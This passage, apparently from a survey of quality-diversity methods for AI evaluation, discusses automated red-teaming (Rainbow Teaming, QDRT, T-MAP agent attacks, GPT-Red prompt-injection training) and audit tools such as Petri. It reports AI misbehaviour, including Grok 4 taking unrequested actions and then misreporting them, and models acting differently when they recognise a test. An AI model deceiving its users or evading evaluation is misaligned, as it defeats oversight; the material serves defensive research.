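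| Who labeled the replies | Share called unsafe | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 78% |

The two models agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other, and Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the models are good substitutes for human raters. But some of this agreement is due to chance. If a person and GPT-4 had each assigned labels at random, at the rates in the table, they would have agreed about 56 percent of the time. The raters had also helped develop the method and applied the same written list of harms that Llama Guard uses, so outsiders might have agreed less.

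The 17 percent of cases on which people disagreed could interest a reviewer more than the rest. Some of the disagreements are probably mistakes, but others may involve replies that the written list doesn't clearly allow or forbid. Somebody still has to decide what the model should do in those cases.

In cybersecurity, the automated judge overcounted successes. The team ran the search with ten kinds of cyberattack on one axis and prompt length on the other. A standard classifier marked every prompt in the finished archives as a success against all four targets. Human experts put the rate at 94 and 92 percent for the two smaller targets and 80 percent for the two larger ones, so up to a fifth of the entries were false alarms. This isn't surprising, because the search had used the same kind of classifier to decide which prompts to keep, and so kept those it wrongly labeled malicious.

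The researchers showed this more directly in another experiment, where they replaced the pairwise comparison in step 6 with Llama Guard's numerical score. The success rate rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search had overfit to Llama Guard's scoring. The search also stalled once the scores reached their maximum, whereas a judge that compares two replies can keep finding one worse than the other.

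### Retraining, then searching again

Developers can also use the archive to fix the model. The team built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, with 1,500 prompts in total. A larger model wrote a safe refusal to each prompt in 12 of the archives. The team trained the small model on these refusals and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three archives.

After the extra training, the share of the 300 prompts that succeeded fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent, or about one prompt. The success rate of a different automated attack also fell, from 14 percent to zero. The model did almost as well as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

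The researchers then ran Rainbow Teaming again from the beginning against the retrained model. After 2,000 iterations, 39 percent of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

Both numbers are correct. The 300 held-out prompts were new to the model, but they probably resembled the training prompts because the same search had produced them against the same earlier version. *AutoRed* (2025) similarly reports that training on one method's prompts markedly improved results on test prompts written in a similar style. The second search, however, could adapt to the retrained model. Anyone who approved that model because it passed the 300 prompts would have missed failures that the same tool could still find.

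Old findings can also mislead when they come from a different model. Prompts found against Mistral 7B succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against Llama 2, so a developer with only that archive might have thought Llama 2 was safe. Prompts from a search aimed at Llama 2 itself succeeded about 95 percent of the time by the same measure. Testing old prompts is still useful for catching faults that have come back, but a changed model needs a new search.

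Samvelyan's team expected further rounds of searching and retraining to make the model more robust, but didn't test this. OpenAI has since done something similar on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack others through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker and a varied group of defending models trained together, so each had to adapt to the other. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time.

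How robust GPT-5.6 looks depends on the test:

- It resisted every attack in a 2025 collection written by human red-teamers.
- When the attacker searched afresh in the same scenarios, it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time.
- On attacks and task types that the team had kept out of training, including the strongest attacks it had, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent.

Here the fresh search was not the hardest test. The held-out sets included attacks selected for their strength and whole areas of work, such as coding, that were missing from the attack training. The fresh search also used the same attacker that had supplied the training material. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that their model doesn't consider. *ReSI* (2026) addresses this risk by choosing the sources of attacks again in each round of retraining, so that the model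 doesn't keep training against one attacker.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. This training used no grid, so a search can get some variety from its targets without anyone having to list categories.

### Can a grid drawn by people contain a surprise?

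The people who designed Rainbow Teaming's grid already knew that language models might help with fraud, and that role play might get them to do it. They had also decided that such help is unacceptable. It is therefore usually clear whether the behavior in a filled cell is allowed, except in borderline cases like those on which the raters disagreed.

The grid can reveal which combinations still work on a particular model and exactly what the model does. In a harmless example, the search looked for trivia questions that varied by topic, question word and length. It found that Llama 2 answered a question about the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick* with "USS Enterprise". People already knew that the model could get questions about books wrong, but hardly anyone would have predicted this mistake. It is also easy to judge, like the hole in the wall of the game map.

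Other behaviors, such as OpenAI's calculator hacking, don't fit any of the grid's ten risk categories. If a model had used its browser as a calculator while answering one of the prompts, this probably wouldn't have affected the judge's choice, because the judge was instructed to pick the more harmful of two replies. The walking robot's grid could surprise its designers partly because its axes measured foot contact, which is neither good nor bad, whereas Rainbow Teaming's axes start from known harms and known ways of asking for them.

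Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that later versions could discover categories automatically. Much of the later work has kept the fixed grid and tried to fill it better.

### Several attackers, one grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes QDRT, a method that trains the models that write the attacks, whereas Rainbow Teaming only gives its mutator instructions. QDRT uses a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. It divides the styles among four attackers and reassigns them every 400 training steps, giving each attacker the styles it already tends to produce.

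During training, the program asks an attacker for a prompt with risk category c and style s. Judge models then assess the prompt and the target's reply, and the attacker's reward is

reward = P(c) × P(s) × P(unsafe)

Here P(c) is the probability that the reply belongs to the requested category, P(s) is the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and P(unsafe) is the probability that the reply is unsafe. Suppose a prompt draws a clearly harmful reply in the right category, with P(unsafe) = 0.9 and P(c) = 0.8. If the prompt also has the right style, with P(s) = 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If it has the attacker's usual style instead, and P(s) is only 0.1, the reward is 0.07, so an attacker can't do well by repeating the same kind of attack.

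QDRT also places each prompt in the grid according to the judge models' classification, as MAP-Elites would. The table shows the results for both methods on QDRT's grid. The average is again the QD-score per filled cell, which here is Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that the reply in a typical filled cell is unsafe.

| Target | Coverage, Rainbow Teaming | Coverage, QDRT | Average, Rainbow Teaming | Average, QDRT |
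|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 96% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 98% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 98% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

For Qwen, the failures in the filled cells were about equally bad with either method, and QDRT's lead comes almost entirely from filling more cells. Rainbow Teaming's coverage may be low partly because it files prompts by what the mutator was supposed to write rather than what it actually wrote. The comparison also favors QDRT because Rainbow Teaming started from a raw set of prompts, while QDRT's attackers first trained on a version of that set that another attack method had already improved.

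A cell counts as covered if any prompt lands in it, so coverage near 100 percent doesn't mean that nearly every cell contains a failure. The averages of 0.62 and 0.69 are low enough that Llama Guard may have rated many of the prompts fairly safe.

QDRT's reliance on Llama Guard is a bigger problem. QDRT trained its attackers to raise Llama Guard's score, then used the same score to measure their success. The same setup led Rainbow Teaming's search to raise Llama Guard's scores at the expense of success as judged by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues had an independent model relabel the attack styles, which lowered QDRT's scores by 2 to 10 percent but left it in first place. However, they kept the original safety scores, and no human raters checked the replies. They also note that a different list of styles could change the scores.

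The three targets in the table are small models from 2024. The researchers also tried the prompts found for Gemma on newer commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat, and QDRT's prompts again did better than those of the other methods.

### What 36 cells out of 216 can mean

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, evolves short recipes for attacks and uses templates for the exact wording. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 of them, or 16.7 percent.

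Here too, a filled cell doesn't have to contain a success, so this doesn't mean that about 17 percent of attacks succeeded. Every strategy tried against Claude 3.5 Sonnet got an ambiguous reply at best, so its archive contained no successes.

The figure also doesn't show that the target is safe in the other 180 cells. The search stopped filling new cells after about 20 of its 30 generations, so it may have reached nearly every cell it could. As on the delivery robot's grid, the search may have missed some cells, and others may be impossible to fill. For example, a template combined with a particular encoding might always produce prompts of roughly the same length. Leaving out the impossible cells, as Mouret and Clune do, would help, but someone would first have to identify them.

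The successes are also hard to interpret. A simple program classified the replies by searching for refusal phrases, and a check of 50 replies suggested that it misclassified about 12 percent, mostly by counting ambiguous answers as refusals. Each prompt also contained the same placeholder request, which named no specific harm, so a model that complied didn't necessarily provide anything dangerous.

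Mitra points out that Claude's uniform replies gave the search no information to guide it. When every prompt gets the same score, the program has no basis for choosing which ones to alter. Mitra doesn't claim that a larger search would fail.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer models had long since replaced them when Mitra ran these tests in January 2026. Mitra nevertheless describes the targets as frontier models available at the time. Two months later, *T-MAP* (2026) showed that results on current models were possible, with targets that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

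T-MAP applies the idea to agents that can send email, run code or change files. Its grid crosses eight kinds of harm with eight attack styles, and an attack counts as a full success only if the agent carries out the harmful task. In the main experiment, against GPT-5-mini in five environments, T-MAP found such attacks for an average of 58 percent of the cells, compared with 33 percent for a method modeled on Rainbow Teaming. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable. The experiments ran in a sandbox without the permission checks that real products often have.

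*T-MAP* also addresses a weakness of coverage as a measure, which Rainbow Teaming's near-copies had exposed. An attacker could fill most of a grid by asking for the same series of actions in many different styles. The researchers therefore also counted the different sequences of tools that the agent used in successful attacks. They found about 22 per environment, while successful attacks filled about 37 of the 64 cells. The two counts don't cover quite the same prompts, but the agent evidently did fewer different things than the number of filled cells suggests. The list of action sequences is probably more useful than the grid to a reviewer who wants to know what an agent might do.

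### Letting the groups form themselves

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) remove the preset grid. Their program sorts prompts with similar text into groups called species, then breeds new prompts from these groups. Species can appear, grow or merge during the search.

Even without a grid, someone has to decide what makes two prompts similar. The researchers compared two measures. One turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. The other uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, and treats two prompts as similar if the model predicts that each implies the other.

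They also compared two ways of grouping prompts. The first requires every prompt to resemble its group's best member, while the second lets prompts join through a chain of neighbors. For example, a question about picking locks might resemble one about opening a safe, which resembles one about robbing a bank, which resembles one about bank fraud. The second method could put all four in one group, although the questions about picking locks and bank fraud have little in common.

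The researchers tested the combinations on 3,139 prompts from earlier searches. Chaining with the first measure produced 167 groups, and 1.7 percent of the grouped prompts were off topic. Chaining with the second measure produced 10 groups, one of which contained 96 percent of the grouped prompts, and 81 percent were off topic. They reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand to establish this. A reviewer who read one example from each group would get a fair overview of the prompts with the first measure, but almost none with the second.

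In new searches, more groups didn't reliably produce more varied prompts. The median final number of groups ranged from 2 to 89 across methods, and the method with 2 tied for the highest median score. The 50 best prompts became more alike over time under every method. Shelar and Desell therefore recommend reporting the number of groups, the scores and the variety of the prompts separately.

Even without the grid, people's expectations still shaped the search. Every run started from the same 50 prompts, taken from existing collections of harmful or risky questions, and the topic labels trace back to those prompts. A moderation tool scored replies for one known kind of harm, illicit content. The search could find new ways of getting such content, but the scoring did not favor keeping a strange reply that the tool rated harmless. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, was again an old model, released more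 than two years before the paper appeared in November 2026.

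## Learning from people which behaviors count as different

Shelar and Desell used no preset grid, but most of the other projects used axes or categories that people defined by hand. A person who can't write down a good measure may still be able to tell which two of three behaviors are most alike. Several methods build a behavior descriptor from such answers.

### Descriptors without people

The main alternative is to let a program find the descriptor in the data. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) describes AURORA, which records the robot's sensor data from each trial. A compression program, often a neural network, learns to reduce each recording to a few numbers that preserve as much of it as possible, and these numbers become the axes. As the search finds new behaviors, AURORA retrains the compression program and recalculates the position of everything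 in the archive.

Compression can work well. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with a hand-chosen descriptor on its simulated robots. But it tends to preserve whatever varies most, which may not be what matters. If a delivery robot records camera images, sunlight in a corridor could change them far more than a person on crutches at the far end. The archive might then keep sunny and cloudy versions of the same trip as different behaviors.

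### Turning comparisons into axes

Lehman and Clune both worked on a method that asks people instead. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, call it QDHF:

1. Show a rater three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first.
2. Train a projection on the answers. It takes a long list of measurements of a solution and combines them into two numbers.
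3. Use these two numbers as the axes of a grid, and run MAP-Elites.
4. Pause the search, draw new sets of three from the archive, and ask the rater about them. Retrain the projection, sort the current solutions into the new grid, and continue.

The program trains the projection four times, at the start and after 10, 25 and 50 percent of the run. Each time it uses a quarter of the total comparisons. The first solutions are random and mostly poor, so the differences between them may not be the ones that matter later.

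For each answer, training tries to reduce the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the positions the projection gives the three solutions, and z₂ is the position of the solution the rater called more like the first. D is the distance between two positions, and m is a fixed margin.

Suppose a rater watches three clips of delivery robots. The first two robots take different routes, but both pass within half a meter of someone. The third takes the same route as the first and keeps well away from people. The rater says the first clip is more like the second than the third. So far, the projection mostly reflects the route, so it places the first two clips 3 units apart and the first and third 1 unit apart. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

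Giving more weight to the distance from people might change these gaps to 1 and 1.5. The order is now right, but the loss is still 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, because the third clip has to be farther away by at least the margin of 1. Once the gaps are 1 and 2.5, the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect. The projection applies the same weights to every clip, so a single answer also moves clips that the rater never saw.

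### How much of the true descriptor QDHF recovers

Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on two tasks where they already knew the right descriptor. In one, a simulated ten-joint arm had to reach as many places as possible, and the true descriptor was the position of its tip. In the other, a robot explored a maze, and the true descriptor was where it stopped. The table shows how much of a grid of true positions each method covered.

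| Source of the descriptor | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA, best of four versions | 63.2% | 20.3% | 46.7% | 23.7% |
| Comparisons made only at the start | 62.7% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 24.4% |
| QDHF | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| True position | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |

"All found" counts every solution the search produced, including those the method later discarded. By this measure, QDHF nearly matches the true descriptor on both tasks, although its lead over AURORA in the maze is no larger than the typical variation between runs.

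A reviewer would receive only the final archive, where the gap is much larger. QDHF's final maze archive covered about half as many places as the archive built with the true descriptor. Two robots that stop in different parts of the maze can land in the same cell of the learned grid, and the archive then keeps only one of them.

A program, not a person, made all of these comparisons. It had access to the true positions and picked whichever solution was closer to the first, giving 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. The results therefore show that QDHF can recover a known descriptor from comparisons, but not that people can supply good comparisons.

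The projection was also fairly easy to learn, because the right descriptor was already in the data and training only had to find the weights. For the arm, the projection received the direction of every segment, and a weighted sum of those directions gives the exact position of the tip. For the maze, it received the robot's position at every moment, including the last.

To imitate human error, the researchers randomly reversed 20 percent of the answers for the arm. Coverage fell from 77.3 to 70.6 percent for all solutions found, and from 59.9 to 37.9 percent for the final archive. That still beats AURORA, but it is a big loss for someone who sees only the archive. Real human errors are less random. If the camera angle hides part of the robot, most raters will probably make the same mistake.

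A third task, generating varied images from a text prompt, had no true descriptor. Its 10,000 comparisons came from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgments of about 20,000 sets of three images. For the evaluation, 50 people per prompt compared images from QDHF with images from ordinary sampling. On prompts about a single subject, people called the QDHF images more diverse in 67 percent of answers and chose the ordinary samples in 25 percent.

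When the prompt asked for a downtown scene, however, QDHF produced day and night views but little other variety. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim probably didn't generalize well to cityscapes. Differences that the substitute rater doesn't detect will probably be missing from the archive.

### What more comparisons buy

On the arm task, QDHF's QD-score rose with the number of comparisons and closely followed the projection's accuracy at predicting judgments held out from training. A team can measure that accuracy without knowing the true descriptor, and collect more judgments if it is too low. But the held-out judgments come from the same raters looking at the same kind of material, so the projection can predict them accurately and still miss a difference that all the raters missed.

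*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents DivHF, a method first released a few days before QDHF in October 2023. DivHF gets more information from each comparison by asking for both the most similar and the most different pair among three solutions, which ranks all three pairs. Wang, Xue and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots, with foot contact as the true descriptor, as in the walking robot's archive. A program again supplied the answers, this time for 25,000 sets of three.

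DivHF ranked all three pairs correctly in 31 to 72 percent of test cases, depending on the robot, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The true descriptor led to a QD-score about 2.5 times as high as DivHF's on average. DivHF probably needed many more comparisons than QDHF because its network had to infer foot contact from a recording of the whole movement.

DivHF had a higher QD-score than QDHF on three of the four robots. However, this test used only the loss function from QDHF and collected all the comparisons in advance, without the repeated rounds that had raised coverage in the final arm archive from 34 to 60 percent.

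Comparisons also take time that raters could spend judging whether behaviors are acceptable. If each comparison takes 30 seconds, 1,000 take about eight hours and 25,000 take more than 200. A rater who spent a minute on each behavior could judge 480 in eight hours. Comparisons don't provide these verdicts, since a rater can say that two robots are alike because both crowd people without saying whether crowding is allowed. The time is well spent only if the resulting archive is much better to review. Letting raters flag any clip that looks wrong while they compare would take little extra time and recover some of the lost verdicts.

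### Real people comparing robots

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to pick the two most similar of three robot arm movements, 100 times each. The researchers used these choices to train a network to describe the movements. Its output predicted the features that mattered about twice as well as an untrained network's did, but the benefit was much smaller than in simulation.

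The participants ran into problems that a simulated rater doesn't have. Some judged the same movements differently depending on the viewpoint. Others found it hard to choose when two features changed at once, for example when one pair of movements matched in height above the table and another in distance from a laptop. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that these two features mattered, and they acknowledge that this almost "engineered" what people paid attention to. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would notice an important difference that nobody had mentioned.

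Labeling one behavior can take less time than comparing three behaviors. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), a person gives each clip a category, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. In a small test, the researchers themselves labeled 400 paths through a two-dimensional space in about 20 minutes, or three seconds each. Thirty percent of their labels differed from a simulated rater's, partly because its hand-written rules didn't match human judgment. Most of the paper's other experiments used simulated labels.

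The agent then earns a reward for behavior in the named categories, and the program picks later clips mainly from those categories too. This suits training a useful robot, and Hussonnois and colleagues consider it desirable that their method learns only skills people find meaningful. But it works poorly for finding unjudged behavior, because a rater might well have marked walking on elbows as irrelevant, and the training would then have favored other gaits.

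### Letting language models compare

Language models can make comparisons without tiring. *QD-Rec* (2026), a recommendation system, uses one to assess whether each new candidate is novel compared with its nearest neighbors in the archive. In *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) use a language model to describe a robot's state, and measure how much the descriptions differ. The user's prompt determines what the descriptions mention, so if it limits them to how far an object has moved, the search ignores every other change.

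A language model can also write the descriptor. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) gave GPT-4o a task, such as turning on a hot tap, and a list of the data the simulator could provide. GPT-4o proposed several descriptors, and the search kept a separate grid for each. The search found more successful movements this way than with a single descriptor written by experts, although the team expects the experts' descriptor to cover more of its own grid in longer runs. The simulator provided positions, contacts and how far the tap had turned, but not force, so no descriptor could directly separate a gentle grip from one that would crack a mug.

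How well models match human judgment depends on the question. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human votes on which of three images is the odd one out. Each question named an aspect to compare, such as color or pose, because the aspect often changes the answer. The images were deliberately difficult, and two people gave the same answer only 67.5 percent of the time. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched a person's answer 58.4 percent of the time. DreamSim, which can't take the aspect into account, did so 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

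Training another model on these votes brought it within three points of human agreement. But models had also proposed the list of aspects, and the researchers acknowledge that the list may systematically omit some. Human raters could get an aspect removed by answering "can't tell", but they didn't add missing ones.

*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts two text replies as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, a definition that would suit a reviewer. Its researchers trained a small classifier on 1,000 such human judgments. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) later tested the classifier on 100 new pairs. The classifier agreed with people on 79 percent of them, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini did when asked directly.

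Small disagreements may add up over a long search. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with models that can read images. The researchers thought the human collection looked more diverse and evocative. People also seemed to take bigger steps. One line of descent chosen by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a similar line chosen by models went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car.

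### Differences that raters can't see

People can teach a program only the differences they notice among the items they are shown. If every early clip shows a moving robot, their answers give the program no information about how much it matters when a robot parks in front of a fire exit.

Repeated rounds of comparisons let raters judge newly found behaviors, but this works only if the difference is visible in the clip. Once the search finds a parked robot, for example, that robot can appear in the next set of comparisons, and the rater can mark it as different. QDHF's results support using repeated rounds, since four worked much better than one.

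Suppose some delivery robots record audio near people's desks, but the raters watch silent video. They compare a clip of a robot that records, a clip of a robot that takes the same route without recording, and a clip of a robot on another route. Any sensible rater will say that the first two are more alike. The triplet loss then moves those two closer together, so they are likely to share a cell, where the search keeps only the robot that delivers more parcels on time. Even if it keeps the recording robot, the reviewer sees an ordinary delivery.

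More rounds don't help. By the fourth round, the rater may have seen robots reverse, queue for the elevator and block a doorway, but none of the clips shows a microphone. The fusion controller that put too much strain on the reactor is a real example of this problem, because a picture of the plasma wouldn't have shown the strain.

Sometimes a hidden feature has a visible side effect. If the recording robots linger beside desks, a rater may treat lingering as a difference, and a reviewer may then ask why they do it. Without such a side effect, someone has to suspect that the hidden information matters and change what raters see, for example by showing the robot's activity log next to the video.

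AURORA could do better here if its recordings included the state of the microphone, because its descriptor doesn't depend on what a rater notices. A team could borrow the separate grids Garrabé and colleagues use, basing one on human comparisons and another on raw sensor data. A robot would then survive if it won a cell in either grid. The reviewer would have more entries to look at and would still need the log to see why two identical-looking deliveries were in different cells.

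## Language models that explore and audit other language models

In most of the projects so far, people decided in advance what a search could vary, such as joint angles, bottle positions or attack styles. A language model can suggest things to try that nobody has listed. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles.

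### A model that sets the tasks

1. Start an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!"
2. Show the scientist a random selection from the archive and ask for an interesting new kind of task. The scientist writes it as a short program, with several examples, instructions for the subject and a way to mark the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
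3. Find the archived tasks with the most similar descriptions, and ask the scientist whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with them. If it isn't, discard it.
4. Have the subject attempt the task several times. A program marks answers when only one is right, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. Store the task and the results, and return to step 2.

The archive records a subject's consistent success on a task as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode. Comparing each task with its nearest neighbors comes from novelty search, but here a model's judgment replaces the distance score.

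With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, at about 10 cents per task. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, debugging, legal interpretation and creative writing. About a fifth of proposals were passing at the end, so the search was still finding tasks that GPT-4o classified as new.

Then, to write a report, the scientist picks out surprising successes and failures in each group, explains what the group has in common, and combines these notes into a summary. A developer can start with the report and then look up individual tasks. Lu and colleagues say it still helps to have a person pick the most surprising examples.

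GPT-4o surprisingly solved a version of Einstein's riddle, a puzzle about who lives in which house, from 17 clues. The researchers couldn't find this version online. But GPT-4o got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong.

Some of the other examples are less clear. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two steps but left "Dog" in place, which the researchers count as a failure to follow simple instructions. Most people would probably agree, but the second step had changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program doing a case-sensitive search for "dog" would have left it alone too.

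One of the successes is also doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify an object's shape from three views, but the object seems to be 7 units tall in the front view and is 5 units tall in the side view. GPT-4o described a pyramid, and the researchers present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. A reviewer therefore has to read the tasks as well as the scores.

Lu and colleagues recruited people online to check the tasks and the scoring. These raters considered 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged GPT-4o's answers, and the automatic judge matched their judgments with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of answers passed by the automatic judge that the raters considered right with the share of answers the raters considered right that the automatic judge passed.

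Suppose people consider 100 answers right, and the judge passes 90 of them along with 20 wrong ones. The F1 score is then 0.86, however many wrong answers there were in total, because F1 ignores the ones the judge correctly failed. The judge would have missed most of the failures if there were 25 wrong answers, but caught nearly all of them if there were 500. Lu and colleagues see broad agreement between the judge and people in the full breakdown, but the judge was somewhat more likely to pass a wrong answer than to fail a right one. It also agreed less with people on the tasks they found very difficult. Both are problems for a reviewer mainly looking for failures.

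### Who decides what is interesting?

Step 3 depends on a language model's idea of what is new and interesting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system as one whose output is both novel and learnable to an observer. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for this definition. Let L(s, k) be the observer's expected error in predicting output k after seeing the first s outputs.

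- The system is novel if, for any s and any later output j, there is an output k further on with L(s, k) > L(s, j).
- It is learnable if L(r, k) < L(s, k) whenever s < r < k.

Someone who has read the first 100 tasks in an archive might have an expected error of 2 when predicting the 200th task and 5 when predicting the 1,000th, so the later task is harder to predict. After they have read 500 tasks, their expected error for the 1,000th might fall to 3, so reading more has improved their prediction. Television static fails the second test because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame.

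Whether a system's output is surprising, and whether someone can learn from it, depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues use the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. An average player finds its moves surprising earlier in its training than an expert does, and eventually can't learn anything from them. The researchers leave open whether a system can be its own observer.

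Automated Capability Discovery comes close to this when GPT-4o plays both roles, although nobody measures how well it predicts the next task. In another run, GPT-4o set tasks for a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and kept 1,395 of them. On one logic puzzle, Llama repeated the same few deductions until it reached its length limit. People already knew that small models do this, but Lu and colleagues count it as a real discovery for GPT-4o because its training data ended before Llama 3 8B came out. That is reasonable as a test of the method, but a reviewer who had used small models would learn little from the result.

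The scientist can also discard a task that would have surprised a person. If one model plays both roles, it might misunderstand a rule, set a task based on the misunderstanding, answer it the same way and mark the answer correct. Human raters can catch this error in the tasks they see, but they don't see tasks that the scientist discarded or never proposed.

Using a different model as the scientist widened the range of tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the tasks for GPT-4o, it kept 2,873 of them, in 46 groups, including quantum-inspired biology and a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. The higher count doesn't prove that Claude was more inventive, because Claude also ran the filter and may have been less strict. But a map of the tasks showed that Claude covered most of the same ground as GPT-4o and went beyond it, which supports the researchers' suggestion to use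 several scientist models. The more unusual tasks are also harder to score, because an invented language, for example, has no existing reference to check answers against.

The filter compares task descriptions, not what the subject did. If a model ignores the last instruction in a cipher, a recipe and a legal summary, the archive may contain three entries for one failure. T-MAP had a similar problem with its grid of attacks, so it also counted the different sequences of actions.

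### Petri and its written seeds

Most of these tasks test what a model can do. Whether it would deceive a user or take drastic action unasked depends more on the situation, and may become clear only after several exchanges. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool for testing this kind of behavior.

A person writes a seed, a set of instructions describing a scenario for testing a target model. One seed, for example, gives the target private information that could clear someone of blame. An auditor model then simulates everything the target interacts with, writing the user's messages and making up the results of any tools the target uses. It can also rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and people can read the transcripts whose scores stand out.

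The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the tool's first tests covered 14 models and found deception and whistleblowing. Whistleblowing is a good example of a behavior that humans need to judge, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a model that finds evidence of fraud in its employer's files should tell anyone outside the company.

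Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once against each target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models scored every transcript. The scores allow comparisons between models, but their absolute values mean little because they depend on how many seeds give a model a chance to misbehave.

xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. When the team read its transcripts, they found that Grok repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misreported it when questioned. The judges scored deception and unprompted initiative separately, so the team had to read the transcripts to see how the two were connected.

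Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic tried to make the audits more realistic by rewriting the seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes made Claude models remark less often that they were being tested, with a median reduction of 47.3 percent. With a reduction of that size, a model that had said so in 30 percent of transcripts would do so in about 16 percent.

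As a side effect, the changes also reduced several models' unprompted initiative, which looked like better behavior. The team read these transcripts and found a likely explanation. Opportunities to misbehave now came later in the conversation, among mundane material, and some models missed or ignored them. A low score can therefore mean that the model resisted a temptation or that it never noticed one. Empty cells in an archive are similarly ambiguous.

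Anthropic also turned off step-by-step thinking in its own and OpenAI's models, hoping to see more varied behavior. That makes sense for exploration, but people often use these models with thinking on, and the models may behave differently then.

Petri has no archive and no reward for novelty. Its variety comes from the people who write the seeds. They brainstorm ideas, drawing on real incidents and other safety research, then remove the redundant ones and revise the seeds after reading the transcripts. The auditor can take a conversation somewhere the seed's author didn't expect, but if nobody writes a seed about an office robot's microphone, the auditor will probably never raise the subject.

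Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests a model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, with the system prompt and tools that users get. Its *Petri Bloom* describes another that saves work by writing the seeds from a description of a behavior, such as flattering the user, though someone still has to name the behavior first.

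### Evolving the seeds

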